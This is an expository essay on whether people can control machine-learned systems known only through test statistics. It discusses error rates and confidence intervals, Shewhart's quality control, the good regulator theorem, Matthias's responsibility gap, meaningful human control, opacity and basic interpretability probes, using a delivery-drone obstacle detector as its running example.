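# Human control over learned systems whose decision rules are known only statistically

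## How a learned system gets its decision rule

A learned system is a machine whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. Examples include the software that spots pedestrians in a car's camera feed and the language model behind a chatbot. Every such system follows a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, but often nobody can state it. Engineers and regulators usually know the rule only through a record of how often the system gave acceptable outputs in tests. Whether people can control a machine they know in this way depends partly on how training produces a rule and on what a test measures.

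### Written rules and fitted rules

Conventional software starts from a specification, which states in advance what the system must do for each kind of input. Suppose a specification requires a car to warn its driver whenever the vehicle ahead is less than two seconds away. A programmer writes that requirement as a comparison between two numbers. A reviewer can check the code against the requirement, and if the warning comes late, someone can look for the faulty line. The two-second threshold is in the program because a person chose it. According to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), the human designer is responsible for implementing the function correctly and, in the ideal case, can even prove formally that it is correct. Whole industries base their safety rules on this kind of checking. For example, certification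 under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, relies on reviewing source code, analysing the order in which its instructions run and proving that its functions are correct (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). These methods require a program that people can read and understand.

This approach fails at its first step when nobody can specify the task. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the software requirements of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and asked how to specify pedestrian recognition, a question nobody has answered well. There is evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples are needed for the rest. So developers collect examples. They might gather a hundred thousand street images, pay people to label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and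 run an optimisation procedure that searches for a program whose outputs match the labels.

The program's structure is fixed, but its parameters are adjustable. In a neural network, the design behind most current systems, an input passes through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and these weights make up most of the model's parameters. The weights start out more or less arbitrary, so the outputs are useless at first. The training procedure runs some examples through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this many times with more examples. Training can produce features that no programmer coded. In an image model, for example, early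 layers can come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers can combine these into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Language models are trained in much the same way on a far larger scale, first on vast amounts of text and then in further rounds that reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones.

The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), describes the method as specifying an objective and then searching the space of possible programs for a network that does well against it. People therefore choose the objective, the data and the form of the network, while the search determines the rule. Nessler and colleagues point out that developers who want accurate classifications commonly optimise a different quantity for technical reasons. One such quantity is cross-entropy, which scores the probability that the model gave to the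 right answer. People can usually predict where the optimisation will end up when there are two or three parameters, but not when there are millions or billions. At that scale, a slight change in the starting values can lead to a very different final model, though many of these models perform about equally well.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the strategies its Claude models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to" their developers. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the machine's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the user aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment.

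The EU's AI Act makes roughly the same distinction. Under Recital 12, the term "AI system" should not cover systems that run on rules defined solely by people. The legal category is broader than learned systems, however, because it also includes systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded by hand.

### Training set, test set and error rate

Developers optimise a network to match a training set, a collection of examples, so that it will generalise, or succeed on cases it has never processed. But the network can match the set by picking up incidental details of those particular examples, a fault that engineers call overfitting. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, while a training set is a finite list that may not be representative. Dangerous cases are often rare,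 so the list may contain few of them. Salay and Czarnecki also estimate, by a weighted count, that about half of the verification and testing methods ISO 26262 recommends do not apply without a specification, even where engineers can interpret the model.

Since nobody can calculate in advance how well a large network will generalise, developers measure it. They run the finished model on a test set of cases that were not used in training, and divide the number of wrong outputs by the number of cases to get the error rate. Nessler and colleagues argue that this figure is meaningful only if the testers draw the cases independently and at random from the domain of the intended application, and no information about those cases has leaked into training. They reject fixed test sets for certification because a fixed public test set will eventually leak information by influencing the engineers who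 design the next model. To guard against such leaks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a testing programme in July 2026 that invites outside organisations to supply datasets nobody else can access, and runs developers' models on them in a closed environment (NIST 2026).

A test of this kind also changes what a single failure shows. In the two-second warning system, one late warning shows that the program violates its specification. For a learned system, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that labeling a picture of a panda as a gibbon does not by itself show that a classifier is defective. Testers can apparently always find such errors, and one in 10,000 cases may be satisfactory. Only the frequency of errors matters, and it is informative only if each kind of input appears in the test about as often as it will in use. Established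 techniques for testing ordinary software with as few cases as possible ignore those proportions.

### Two senses of "statistical"

A learned system's decision rule is known only statistically when people have no general statement of what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried, and rely instead on frequencies measured in tests. The rule need not be secret or random. Anyone who has the model's file can read every parameter in it, and some developers publish theirs for download. A trained image classifier, for example, is essentially a long fixed calculation that normally gives the same picture the same label each time it runs.

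Ordinary programs show a milder version of the same thing. Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA about hand-written software, observed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out as hardware does; it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs come from a changing world, and some of them trigger a fault, so failures occur irregularly and a probability describes them well, even though all the randomness comes from the inputs. If each input independently has a probability *p* of triggering a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, a fault triggered by one input in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing within 10,000 inputs.

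Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Nothing about the program was random, but observers could not work out its rule from the replies. Even people who have the program of a large trained network are partly in the observers' position, although research on the insides of models helps them somewhat. Learned systems are usually far more regular than Turing's program, and similar inputs mostly get similar outputs. Still, Nessler and colleagues warn that among three or four inputs a network handles properly, there may be another where it fails.

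Randomness in the strict sense is a separate matter, and language models have some of it too. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that such a model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. A further component may then draw one token using a pseudo-random number generator. The chosen token joins the input for the next step, so an early difference can grow. A customer-service agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text, might ask the customer a question in one run and recommend passing the case to a human in another. This randomness can in principle be removed. Hydari and Iqbal show that the same step gives the same output if the weights, the input, the decoding method, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment are all fixed.

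The last of those conditions is hard to meet in practice. Users can tell a model always to take the highest-scoring token, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why the text may vary even then. Servers process requests in batches, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on the batch. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digit of a score. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores highest.

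A single score can hide two kinds of uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the institute published in February 2026, distinguishes variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent on any single question but varied more from one question to the next. This difference matters to anyone supervising such a system, because asking again may expose an inconsistent answer but will not expose an error that the system makes every time. Switching off all the randomness in a language model would make its answers repeatable, but people would understand its decision rule no better.

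### Twelve errors in a thousand cases

Suppose a tester runs a car's trained pedestrian classifier on 1,000 new images, drawn at random from the streets where the car will drive, and finds 12 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 1.2%.

Another thousand images would probably have given a somewhat different count, so the tester should also report a range. For small numbers of failures, NIST's statistics handbook recommends exact intervals based on the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible error count for a given true rate. The lower limit is the true rate at which 12 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For this test, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. The 95% confidence level means that if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times with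 fresh images, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A system has statistical adequacy when a test shows, at a stated confidence level, that its error rate is below an agreed limit under stated conditions. This classifier has an estimated error rate of 1.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1%. It is therefore statistically adequate if the limit is 3%, but the test has not established that it is adequate if the limit is 1.5%. The definition combines the elements that Nessler and colleagues consider necessary: a precisely described domain from which testers can draw random cases, a minimum performance that reflects acceptable risk, and a valid test. Levy and Perl think a public authority should set the acceptable failure probability before any testing begins. In their view, no engineering calculation can supply that number, and they compare it to a speed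 limit, which reflects a level of accidents that society has implicitly agreed to tolerate.

Even if a system meets its limit, its overall error rate of 1.2% does not show which image it will get wrong next, although the tester can examine the 12 it has already got wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 images show streets at night and all 12 errors are among them. The error rate is then 24% for the night images and zero for the rest, but the overall rate is the same as if the errors were spread evenly. Which rate matters depends on the reference class, the set of cases over which the tester counts errors.

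The error count also doesn't show what caused the errors. Dark coats might explain all 12, or each might have a different cause. A missed child and a false alarm about a lamp post each count as one error, so a tester who cares about the difference has to choose a separate measure before the test.

The test conditions, meaning the mix of cases used to measure the system, may also differ from the conditions of use, the mix it meets once deployed. Nessler and colleagues imagine measuring how often a knife fails to cut a vegetable in private kitchens across Europe. The same knife would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen or in a household in China. Similarly, a classifier trained on summer streets may do worse in snow, and the 1.2% figure doesn't show how much worse.

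A manager deciding whether to let this classifier apply a car's brakes has a rate, an interval, a description of the streets where the images were taken, and 12 pictures of failures. Does this information give the manager, or anyone else, control over what the car does?

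## What controlling a system requires

What controlling a system requires depends on what "control" means. Engineers usually mean keeping some quantity close to a target. Philosophers who ask whether people control a machine tend to also require a person who can answer for what the machine does.

Suppose a company flies delivery drones over a city. Each drone carries an obstacle detector, a neural network that the company's engineers trained on labelled camera images to pick out wires, branches, people and anything else in the flight path. When the detector reports an obstacle, hand-written software steers the drone around it. The engineers stopped adjusting the network's weights before the drones went into service. In tests over the same city, the detector missed 2 of every 1,000 obstacles, and nobody can state the rule it follows.

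### Goals, measurements and feedback

To hold its height, the drone needs a goal (60 metres), a measurement (air pressure, which falls with height) and a means of acting (the rotors). Software compares the measured height with the goal, speeds up the rotors if the drone is too low, and measures again a fraction of a second later. Engineers call this feedback, because the result of each action becomes an input to the next. It works without identifying why the drone sank. A gust, a heavy parcel and a failing battery can each leave the drone a metre too low, and the software responds to all three in the same way.

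In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) treat a regulator as good if it responds to each disturbance that pushes a system towards bad outcomes in a way that keeps the outcome within an acceptable set. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary, so the hunter has to adjust for them to hit the bird.

Conant and Ashby also distinguish regulation that waits for an error from regulation that responds to its cause. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They consider waiting for errors inferior, since some variation always gets through.

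A drone company that retrains its detector after each collision has to wait for a collision before it can correct an error. It could instead ground the fleet whenever fog is forecast, if it knew that the detector misses more obstacles in fog. A tally of misses by weather might show this, and the company would not need to know how the network processes a foggy image.

### Prediction within limits

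Factories faced a similar problem long before learned systems existed. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asked how much a product may vary and still be under control. He gave the example of writing the letter *a* repeatedly and trying to make every copy the same. Nobody can do it, because the paper, the pencil and the writer's surroundings vary in too many ways to list, yet one person's letters stay within a certain range and look different from another person's. Shewhart concluded that a quality varies even when it is controlled. He defined a phenomenon as controlled if past observations let people predict, within limits, how it will vary, which means they can give at least a rough probability that the next result will fall within those limits.

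The obstacle detector can meet this definition. Suppose the fleet encounters 10,000 obstacles a week, and engineers find the misses afterwards by reviewing flight recordings. At 2 misses per 1,000, they should expect about 20 a week. If the detector has the same independent chance of missing each obstacle, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and nearly every week's count will fall between 7 and 33. After a week with 50 misses, the engineers would have reason to look for a cause, such as a dirty batch of lenses or a new kind of cable. Shewhart used limits this way, treating a result outside them as a sign that a routine had broken down and that someone should find and remove the trouble.

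Prediction is only part of what people ordinarily mean by control. Shewhart gives the time of a solar eclipse as an example of something predictable in this sense, but nobody can change when an eclipse happens. The manufacturers he had in mind could stop the line or change the raw material, so he could take their power to act for granted in his definition. With the drones, we need to ask who has that power.

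An operator can also intervene too much. Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, learned around 1920 that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from the average can make the product more variable, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics. Suppose a machine cuts rods that have the right length on average, each with an independent random error of variance σ². After every rod, the operator moves the setting to offset that rod's deviation from the right length. Each new rod's deviation is then its own random error minus the previous rod's, so the variance doubles to 2σ². Retraining a network is more complicated than moving a dial, but a company that retrains after every missed wire takes a similar risk, because each time it replaces a detector whose miss rate it has measured with one whose miss rate it hasn't.

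### What the good regulator theorem proves

None of this requires anyone to understand the detector. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem seems to contradict this, and people often cite it to show that whoever controls a system must have a model of it. The proof is short enough to check.

Let *S* be the state of the system, whose possible values have fixed probabilities, and let *R* be the regulator's response. Together they determine the outcome *Z*. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*), which is low when a few outcomes account for most cases. An optimal regulator makes H(*Z*) as small as possible. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 for two equally likely outcomes, about 0.97 for a 60–40 split, and 0 for a certain outcome.

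Within any one state, every response that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability towards the response with the more common outcome would make the outcome probabilities more unequal. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Keeping one of the responses in each state and discarding the rest therefore does not change the outcomes, and it reduces the regulator to a function, *R* = *h*(*S*), that assigns one response to each state.

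Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean only that function. They acknowledged that regulators that are not models may do equally well, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex. They still thought the result made model-building compulsory for anyone designing a complex regulator, and expected it to become the basis of a theoretical neurology.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), objects that the claim is false if "model" has its usual meaning, a reconstruction of a system's variables and structure from some information about them. Under the 1970 definition, a device that copied the system's state into its output would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state. And low entropy only means that the outcomes are alike, so a drone that flew into the same wall on every trip would have an outcome entropy of zero.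 Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point to practical counterexamples to the broader claim, noting that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

Wentworth's repair changes the problem. The regulator receives some information *X*, stores a summary *M*, later receives more information *Y*, and only then acts. It must contain a real model if four conditions hold:

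- It makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- Storage is costly, so the summary is as small as it can be without making the decisions worse.
- The later information is varied enough. Whenever two values of *X* justify different beliefs about the system, there is some *Y* for which the best action differs.

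Under these conditions, *M* corresponds exactly to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing *X*. Storing two values of *X* separately wastes space if they justify the same probabilities, but merging them would eventually lead to a worse decision if they justify different ones.

The repaired theorem is about ideal regulators, so it proves nothing about a particular drone company. But it suggests that how much a supervisor needs to know depends on how many different decisions they may face. A supervisor who can only launch or ground the fleet may need only a collision probability and an idea of how bad a collision would be. One who might also have to choose a detour, overrule an alarm or change the software needs to know far more, though a detailed table of probabilities could still supply that knowledge. Neither theorem shows that a controller must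 know the system's decision rule.

### The responsibility gap

A company could keep its weekly misses within limits and still have nobody who answers for the wire that one drone hit. This is the kind of case that concerns Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
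2. That kind of control depends on being able to predict and influence the machine's behaviour. An operating manual gives the operator this ability, because it sets out what the machine will do in normal use.
3. Nobody can adequately predict or influence a machine that learns. Its makers cannot read its rule off the weights, and the rule may change in use. The machine may also be too fast or too well informed for a human to supervise.
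4. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of the things these machines do, and nobody is justly responsible for them.

The shared understanding of how people use candles serves as a kind of operating manual. An owner who burns the house down with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias then imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation.

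Matthias rejects statistical prediction in a footnote as a useful answer to the question of responsibility, because it does not guarantee against errors, even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. If this is right, the drone company's test report is no use in answering that question either.

But the footnote sets the standard too high. Shewhart's manufacturers had no guarantee against defective goods either, and people still held them responsible for what they sold. Matthias's own examples also include people who exercise control with only statistical knowledge. The programmers of a system that looks for cancer cells deliberately accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the product without properly advertising its dangers.

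Matthias's argument is weaker for the drone in one respect, because the detector doesn't learn in service, so the network that flies is the same one the engineers tested. The company could write a manual stating that the detector misses about 2 obstacles in 1,000 over this city, and describing the weather and light in which engineers measured that rate. The manual would give an operator a good idea of how many obstacles the detector will miss in a year of flights. But the operator still couldn't foresee that a particular drone will miss a particular wire on a given day, so Matthias's argument still has force on that point.

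### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Some philosophers deny that control requires foresight of each act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of guidance control in 1998 to explain when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. In their theory, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons, so that the person would act differently in a reasonably broad range of situations where there was strong reason to. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go outside and rescue someone, but cannot make himself do it, fails this requirement. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. To own it, people have to recognise that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame or praise them for the effects.

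*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends this theory to machines by treating them as part of the mechanism through which people act. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select their own targets, where campaigners wanted human control to mean more than a person pressing a button when a light came on.

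One of their examples answers part of Matthias's argument. People who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, even though they could not predict how it would land, because they chose the method and knew what it was. Similarly, a manager who launches drones knowing that they miss 2 obstacles in 1,000 can own the consequences of a miss. But ownership alone isn't enough for control, because a coin doesn't respond to reasons.

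Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which concerns what a person would believe if the facts were different. The drone's detector should report a wire if, and only if, there is one ahead, across a wide variety of surroundings. The whole system should also respond to changes in people's reasons. If the city asks the company to keep away from a funeral, the drones should take another route.

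Probabilistic systems can satisfy this condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in practice people may have to set a threshold for how much reliability counts as tracking. This brings tracking close to statistical adequacy, but tracking is still more demanding. They describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies perfectly but turned out to be responding to snow in the background. Similarly, a drone's wire detector might respond to pylons. In a city where every wire hangs between pylons, it would have a low error rate without tracking wires.

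What people know about the errors matters too. A crew that knows its fuel gauge always reads 10% too high can work out how much fuel is left, but a new crew that hasn't been told will overestimate it. This suggests that statistical knowledge helps, at least when errors follow a pattern. Operators who know that the detector tends to miss thin wires at dusk can plan around this even if no engineer can explain it.

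The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and who can also recognise that others may fairly hold them to account for it. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the drone's engineers know its weaknesses but think that safety is the flight manager's job, while the manager accepts the job but does not know the weaknesses, the system fails the condition. The company also cannot meet the condition just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act.

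Kozlovski also asks whether this person needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. The framework is deliberately vague about this so that it can apply in many fields. The answer matters greatly for learned systems, because a good test report could teach the flight manager how the detector typically behaves, but no one at the company knows much about its inner logic. The fuel gauge and coin examples both suggest that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven should accept the weaker requirement, since the people in them know what to expect and don't need to know the inner workings.

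However, knowledge of a system's typical behaviour supports responsibility only for the kinds of behaviour that someone has measured. Kozlovski discusses an executive, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but its reasoning is hidden and Herbert has good grounds to believe it is fair. Some philosophers argue that he isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he had no access to what made the decision wrong. A drone manager who relied on a certificate might be in the same position if the miss rate for, say, people in wheelchairs was much higher than the certified rate.

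Reasons do not always settle what to do, which is another difficulty for tracking. A drone may have to choose between a quiet route over a playground and a noisy one past a hospital, and the reasons for each may not make either one better. Kozlovski argues that the framework barely covers such cases. Engineers therefore sometimes have no correct answer to compare the drone's choice with, and so no error to count.

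Control in this sense doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and gets the intended result has meaningful control over it. A company that understood its drones perfectly and flew them low over gardens to save battery would also control them.

### Choosing what to delegate

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, focuses on the decisions people give a machine rather than on the machine itself. Robbins argues that people keep control by giving opaque machines only descriptive decisions, such as whether an image shows a man, a black bag or an indoor scene. People should make any decision that involves a value judgement, such as labelling someone "bad", which is purely evaluative, or "suspicious", which mixes description with evaluation. If a machine applies these labels for reasons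 nobody can inspect, people have given up part of the decision about how the world ought to be. Robbins would have the machine report that a person is alone and loitering, and leave a human to decide whether that is suspicious.

The obstacle detector passes this test easily because its output, such as "wire, twelve metres ahead", is a description that someone can check. A network that rated gardens as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" places to land would fail. The company could instead have the network report a flat surface three metres wide with a dog on it, and let people decide, perhaps through a written rule, where landing is acceptable.

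This is useful advice about where to put a learned component, but it doesn't address the drone's main danger. Missing a wire is a purely descriptive mistake, and it can make the drone crash onto someone. Robbins wants humans to be able to verify descriptions when necessary, but checking the recording after a crash is too late to prevent it. Even a detector that outputs only descriptions also depends on a value judgement, because someone has to weigh missed wires against needless swerves when deciding how confident it must be before it reports a wire.

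### Control by degrees

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) adapts the conditions of tracking and tracing to scientific research. A scientific tool should conform to the standards of its discipline, and scientists should be able to follow how it reached its result. The more fully a tool meets these conditions, the more control a laboratory has. Ratti is replying to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that the opacity of neural networks pushes humans away from the centre of science.

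Ratti agrees that opacity reduces control, but only for certain goals. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer works need to match the parts of a model to genes and processes, and to see how those fit together. They cannot do this with a very large network. Opacity does much less harm when they want to sort tumours into molecular types, because they can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. Avoiding obstacles is more like sorting tumours, since engineers can compare the detector's outputs with what was in the flight path. Opacity becomes a serious problem when an investigator wants to know why a drone flew into a particular wire.

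People also make many decisions before a network produces anything. They choose the data, and may have to give up some quality to represent a neglected group properly. They also choose how to measure performance. For the drone's obstacle detector, two such measures are recall, the share of real obstacles it reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are real. Engineers can run the detector at several confidence thresholds, measure both at each one, and decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a wire. This decision changes what the drones do, and engineers can make it without knowing the detector's decision rule.

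Ratti claims that such choices give only partial control, which seems right. Selecting 5,000 images of wires at dusk will probably improve the detector at dusk, but the engineers cannot tell in advance what else will change. Ratti also points out that tools influence the people who use them. Biologists whose networks predict well but explain little may come to value prediction more. A drone company could similarly start to define safety as misses per thousand because that is what its tests measure.

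### Whose reasons reach the system

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, add that a system can track people's reasons, or respond to them, only if it receives them. They argue that epistemic injustice can keep those reasons from reaching it. Epistemic injustice occurs when prejudice leads others to give someone's word too little credit, or when people lack the shared concepts to describe what has happened to them.

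The main example is NarxCare, a tool in the United States that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. The company has not fully disclosed what goes into the score, but one reported factor is how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. A long trip may mean that the patient is shopping around for drugs, or simply lives in the countryside. In one case a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score, without giving her a chance to explain. Her record turned out to include medicine for her pet. Doctors are formally free to disregard the score, but those who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high one risk legal liability and even the loss of their licence.

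Suppose the drone flies over a housing estate where residents string washing lines between balconies every weekend. The engineers collected their images on weekday flights, so the lines appear in neither the training set nor the test set. The residents know the lines are a danger. If the company never asks them, or dismisses their complaints because it thinks people on that estate always complain, its figure of 2 misses per 1,000 will still be accurate for the obstacles it counted, but it won't cover the washing lines.

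This could be called a failure of justice rather than of control, since the company may be getting exactly the service it wants. The 2018 account gives that view some support, because it allows a commander with bad reasons to have control. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio would ask who decided that only the company's reasons were relevant, and warn against confusing relevant reasons with those of the dominant party. I don't think tracking can settle this dispute, because someone has to say whose reasons count before anyone can test whether a system responds to them. But the requirement is useful in practice however the dispute is settled, because people outside the company may know about conditions that its tests left out. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that such testimony may matter less in some cases, for example in radiology, where most of the relevant information is in the scan.

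### Four powers

The accounts differ partly because they concern different powers that a person in charge might have. These include deciding whether the drones fly at all, limiting the conditions in which they fly, stopping or correcting a single manoeuvre, and repairing the detector. A person can have one of these powers without the others, and each requires different knowledge.

A manager can decide whether to deploy a detector without knowing its decision rule. Suppose that only 1 miss in 50 ends in a collision, because most missed obstacles lie slightly to one side of the drone's path. Twenty misses a week would then cause about 21 collisions a year. The manager can consider how much harm each collision does and compare the total with the harm from accidents that delivery vans would cause on the same rounds. The manager also needs the authority to refuse deployment, and evidence that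 the tests resembled the service the company plans to run. With this information, the manager can roughly predict the consequences of flying, but whether tested reliability justifies relying on a detector that no one understands is a separate question.

To limit the conditions of use, the company needs to know under which conditions errors occur. Suppose that dusk accounts for a tenth of the 10,000 weekly encounters but for 15 of the 20 misses. The miss rate is then 1.5% at dusk and about 0.06% the rest of the time. Grounding the fleet at dusk would remove three quarters of the misses and about a tenth of the encounters. The company can do this without knowing why dusk is difficult, but the method works only for conditions that someone thought to record and that the company can recognise before a flight. If the misses instead all involved a certain grey cable against a certain kind of cloud,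 the engineers might never think to check for that combination. Knowing the decision rule would help because it could point to conditions that nobody had suspected.

A miss rate does little to help an operator stop or correct a single act, because it doesn't show whether the detector is missing an obstacle now. An operator who knew the rule could work out what the detector will do with the present image, but a separate source of information about the obstacle is more practical. This could be the operator's own view of the wire, or a laser rangefinder with a written rule that halts the drone whenever anything comes within ten metres. Neither requires knowing how the detector works. Time is usually the harder constraint. If the drone is flying at 15 metres per second, an operator who first sees the wire 30 metres away has two seconds to notice that the detector hasn't reported it, decide that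 this is an error and take over. The rangefinder doesn't depend on a person reacting in time, though it may miss thin wires too.

Repair depends most on knowing the rule. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, which stored their knowledge as explicit statements that a programmer could inspect and correct one at a time. The drone's engineers have no such statement about wires to correct. They can add images of the missed wires to the training data, retrain the detector and check whether its miss rate has fallen. But retraining may also change how the detector handles branches or people, so they have to test those again. To fix only the one fault, they would need to know which part of the network's calculation produces it and what else depends on that part.

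## What can be found out by looking inside a model

The drone company's engineers can read every weight in their obstacle detector, but they cannot find the part that makes it miss thin wires at dusk. Philosophers call this opacity, meaning that a person cannot know the facts about how a system works that matter for judging its output. Whether inspection can help depends on what is hidden and from whom.

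### Opaque to whom, and about what

Much of the philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of it that matters for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys wrote this stronger definition, which Ratti quotes, with computer simulations in mind.

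In both versions, opacity depends on who is trying to understand the model. The same detector can be more opaque to the flight manager than to the engineers, and it can become less opaque as tools improve or more opaque after an update. Both versions also leave open which elements matter. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, compares an imaginary score for cancer risk with COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether an offender will offend again. Both scores use a person's postcode. A patient may accept the explanation that people in their postcode get more of a certain cancer because the area was once a toxic waste site. A prisoner who is refused parole can fairly object to the same sort of explanation, since what matters is what this prisoner would do.

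Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a program secret, a person may lack the training to read it, or the method itself may produce something that even experts with full access can't follow. With the drone, a city inspector may face all three obstacles if the company treats the detector as a trade secret. The flight manager can open the file but can't read code. The engineers have both access and training, but they still can't explain how the weights together produce the detector's output. A court order would give the inspector access and a programming course would help the manager, but afterwards neither would know more than the engineers. Sullivan points out that COMPAS is opaque for two of these reasons, because its maker won't disclose the algorithm and because it relies on machine learning.

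Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes between knowing a system's algorithm, knowing the code that carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. The engineers know the detector's code, and if the drone stores its images and internal values, they can also reconstruct the run in which it missed a wire. They don't know the detector's algorithm, meaning a general account of how it gets from pixels to "wire". They do know the algorithm of the hand-written steering software, but they may never find out why it failed on one flight if the cause was an overheated chip that left no record.

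In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a model works from not knowing what it has learned. Suppose the engineers paint the pylons out of their test images and the detector stops reporting the wires. They have found out that it relies on pylons, but not how it computes its output. They could also follow one image through every multiplication in the network, and so know how it produced its output for that image, without noticing that any of the numbers had to do with pylons.

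It is especially hard to state what a network has learned when people have no concept for it. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry, where specialists who build a model by hand might give it a measurement they already know how to interpret, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network that works from the raw scan constructs its own measurements, which may not match anything in the textbooks.

### Linking internal activity to a concept

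Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's decision rules from its weights and internal activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's abilities well enough to serve practical ends.

Researchers often begin with a correlation. For each input, every neuron (or unit) in the network has a numerical value, its activation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) illustrates the simplest method, called a linear probe, with a toy network of three neurons. A researcher runs many texts about cats through it, averages the activations, and gets 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction in a three-dimensional space. If the activations for a new text lie far along that direction,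 the text is probably related to cats. A careful researcher also compares the cat averages with the activations for texts about other things, since some neurons are active whatever the subject.

A probe can show that information about cats is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, for example by setting a neuron's activation to zero or by adding or subtracting a direction, and then check whether the output changes as predicted.

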